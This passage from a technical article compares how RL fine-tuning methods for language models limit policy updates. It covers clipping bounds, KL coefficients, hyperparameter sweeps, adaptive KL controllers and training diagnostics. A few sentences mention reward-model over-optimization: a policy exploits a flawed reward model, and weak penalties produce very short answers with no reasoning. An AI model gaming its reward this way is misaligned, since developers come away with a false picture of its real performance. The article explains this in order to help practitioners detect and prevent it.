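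| *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* | November 2025 | β = 0.001; 0.8 to 1.24 | cost per nat, and the sampled token's ratio |
| PPO | July 2017 | 0.8 to 1.2 | the sampled token's ratio |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0.8 to 1.28 | the sampled token's ratio |
| *DeepSearch* | September 2025 | 0.8 to 1.28 | the sampled token's ratio |
| Zhong and colleagues | October 2026 | 0.8 to 1.24 | the sampled token's ratio |
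| GSPO | July 2025 | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | the geometric mean of a response's ratios |
| DPPO | February 2026 | δ = 0.15 or 0.2; δ = 0.05 | change in the sampled token's probability; its binary KL divergence |
| LGPO | November 2026 | −0.15 | average log-probability above which training ignores a response |

### Why the numbers are not comparable

Suppose an update multiplies the probability of one token in a 1,000-token response by 1.2, PPO's upper bound, and leaves the other sampled tokens' probabilities unchanged. The table compares the effect for a common token and a rare one.

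| Measure | Limit | From 0.5 to 0.6 | From 0.01 to 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio (PPO) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Change in probability (DPPO) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Binary KL divergence (DPPO) | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Mean ratio of the response (GSPO) | 1.0004 | 1.00018 | 1.00018 |

Both changes reach PPO's limit. By DPPO's first measure, the common token's change is half of the maximum allowed, and the rare token's is only 1% of it. GSPO would allow two such changes in the response and clip at the third, even though its margin of 0.0004 is 500 times smaller than PPO's 0.2.

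Li, Wu and colleagues give a partial conversion from ratio limits to KL limits. If the ratio of every token in the vocabulary stayed between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence at that position would be at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 nats for ε = 0.2. But keeping the divergence below 0.02 nats does not keep every ratio in that range, because a rare token can still become 100 times as likely.

The same symbol can also refer to different quantities. TRPO's δ limits the average KL divergence over a batch, while DPPO's limits the change at a single token. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), δ limits an estimate of the average KL divergence over one response, and the software drops any response whose estimate exceeds δ. The estimate is never higher than the true average, so every dropped response exceeds the limit, but some kept responses may exceed it too.

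A narrower clipping range can even mean a weaker limit. One version of the method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) clips token ratios to between about 0.95 and 1.05. These ratios compare the policy with the reference policy, and the clipped values only determine the size of a penalty. Once a token's probability has moved by about 5%, moving it further doesn't increase the penalty, and the token still contributes to the gradient. Narrowing the range would lower the maximum penalty.

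The appropriate KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward. If a reward model's scores double, β must double as well to keep the same balance. GRPO mostly removes this dependence by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that GRPO, unlike PPO, also puts the penalty in the loss. A coefficient of 0.02 therefore sets a different limit in InstructGPT than in *Rewarding the Unlikely*.

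### Sweeps and what they found

The most direct way to choose a setting is a sweep, which means training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out problems. Lian did this for GRPO's KL coefficient, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown. Coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best accuracy. Smaller coefficients did not improve it, and 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, made it much worse.

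The reward is a more likely explanation for *DeepSeekMath*'s larger coefficient than group size. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model, which gives a policy more to exploit than Countdown's checker does. Lian suggests a larger coefficient for small groups of responses because their advantages are noisier, but *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and Lian used at most 8. Even with the checker, Lian found that weak penalties led to very short answers, some with no reasoning. Giving more weight to the reward for correct formatting countered this, so a stronger penalty was not the only remedy.

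Zhong and colleagues tested clipping bounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, keeping the lower bound at 0.8 and varying the upper one. Entropy collapsed with an upper bound of 1.2 but stayed stable at 1.24, which also gave the highest average scores in both mathematics and general reasoning. A much higher bound, or no clipping, made training unstable.

The difference between upper limits of 1.2 and 1.24 is small for a single batch but compounds over many batches, as with DAPO's limit of 1.28. The result may not apply to ordinary GRPO, because training on a stronger model's solutions can itself reduce entropy.

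The number of updates per batch also affects how much a limit matters. Zhong and colleagues' method, which uses clipping, remained stable with both two and four updates per batch. LUFFY, a similar method without clipping, became unstable late in training with two updates and collapsed midway through training with four, though clipping is not the only difference between the methods.

A sweep can mislead if its runs are too short. Zhang and colleagues' Countdown run with a small KL penalty collapsed so late that a 300-step sweep would have missed the collapse. Scoring held-out problems with the same flawed reward model also cannot reveal over-optimization. The InstructGPT researchers avoided this by having people rate the models.

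Researchers often don't sweep the limits for the methods they compare against. *CE-GPPO* (2025) used published bounds for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and set CISPO's bounds to 0.2 on either side of 1. The ScaleRL experiments later favored much looser settings for both CISPO and GSPO. A method can therefore lose a comparison because its limits were poorly chosen.

### Aiming for a distance

A developer can also choose a target KL divergence and let the software adjust β. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used such a controller in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. After each batch, the software estimates the policy's KL divergence from the starting model ρ, calculates the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction:

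$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

It then updates the coefficient:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats and β is 0.1. If the measured divergence is 15 nats, the error is 0.5. The software limits this to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the divergence is 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, while PPO's adaptive penalty can double it after one. The slower adjustment suits a divergence that builds up over the whole run, and it prevents one noisy estimate from changing the penalty much.

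A target in nats keeps its meaning when the scale of the reward changes, but it still depends on response length, and the developer must decide how much divergence is safe. All the recipes in the table above that use a KL penalty keep β fixed.

Early stopping limits the total distance the policy moves without using a coefficient. Zhong and colleagues, for example, evaluated the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy instead of the last one. This works only if the validation score measures what developers care about. Some PPO software also stops reusing a batch once the policy has moved too far from the policy that generated the batch.

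### Using observed likelihoods

To set LGPO's threshold, Zhang and colleagues recommend sampling responses from the model, computing each response's average token log-probability, and choosing a value that roughly the most likely 10% to 20% of responses exceed. Their threshold of −0.15 worked for two models and two tasks without adjustment.

The share of responses above a fixed threshold can change during training, so developers should keep checking it after training starts.

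### Tuning clipping and the penalty together

Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the clipping bounds together with the KL coefficient. They set the bounds at the largest changes that the best policy under the KL penalty could make to a response's probability. Narrower bounds could clip this policy, which is the target of training, and wider bounds would let large ratios add noise.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 10, the interval is 0.82 to 1.22, close to PPO's. At β = 0.04, the upper bound would be $e^{50}$, too high to have any practical effect. The rule is therefore impractical for calculating bounds in current recipes, which also use normalized advantages and usually clip single tokens. It is more useful for showing that clipping should be tighter when the penalty is stronger, so bounds that work without a penalty may not be the best ones with it.

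### Signs that a limit is too tight or too loose

Developers can monitor several quantities during training, but few of them identify the problem on their own.

| Quantity | Limit may be too tight | Limit may be too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | levels off early | rises, then falls |
| KL divergence from the reference | stays low while the score hardly improves | rises quickly without a better score |
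| Entropy | falls toward zero | rises sharply as the score falls |
| Gradient size | stays small while the score hardly improves | grows or fluctuates strongly |
| Response length | little change on tasks that need longer reasoning | shrinks or grows suddenly |

In Lian's sweep, weaker penalties led to larger gradients and a larger KL divergence without improving accuracy. The strongest penalty, β = 0.04, kept the divergence low but also held back learning.

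Falling entropy is harder to interpret because the remedy can be to loosen one limit or to tighten another. The upper clipping bound may be too tight, as in the runs by Zhong and colleagues, but NVIDIA found that adding a small KL penalty also helped to keep entropy up.

Higher entropy does not always come with higher reward. With 16 updates per batch on Countdown, Zhang and colleagues measured a final entropy of 2.21 for GRPO and 0.80 for LGPO, but LGPO had the higher reward.

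The share of clipped tokens is most useful for comparing runs of the same method. On Countdown, GSPO clipped far fewer tokens than LGPO discarded, yet both trained stably. A rising share can mean the bounds are too tight or the updates have become too large. When Lian added an entropy bonus to PPO, the share of clipped tokens and the KL divergence increased, while accuracy fell.

### What model developers disclose

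Recent model reports describe different kinds of clipping. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 were trained with GRPO, which clips at the token level, while Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet were trained with GSPO, which clips whole responses.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that GRPO was used, but only for part of the training process. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and instruction following, then combined them into one model using on-policy distillation. The limits on each specialist's training therefore do not directly determine how far the final model moves from its starting point.

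*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes reinforcement learning in three stages, for reasoning, agent tasks and general abilities. The developers used on-policy distillation between stages to prevent forgetting. For agent tasks, they divided each token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled, and dropped the token if the ratio was too high or too low. GRPO's usual clipping would keep some of these tokens. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, a similar two-sided mask tended to make training collapse, but those tests used much smaller models.

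Researchers can tell little from an algorithm's name about how strictly it limits updates. To reproduce those limits, they would also need the clipping bounds, the KL coefficient and its reference policy, the learning rate, and the number of updates per batch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish a full set of these values for their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how similar those models' limits are to the ones in open research.
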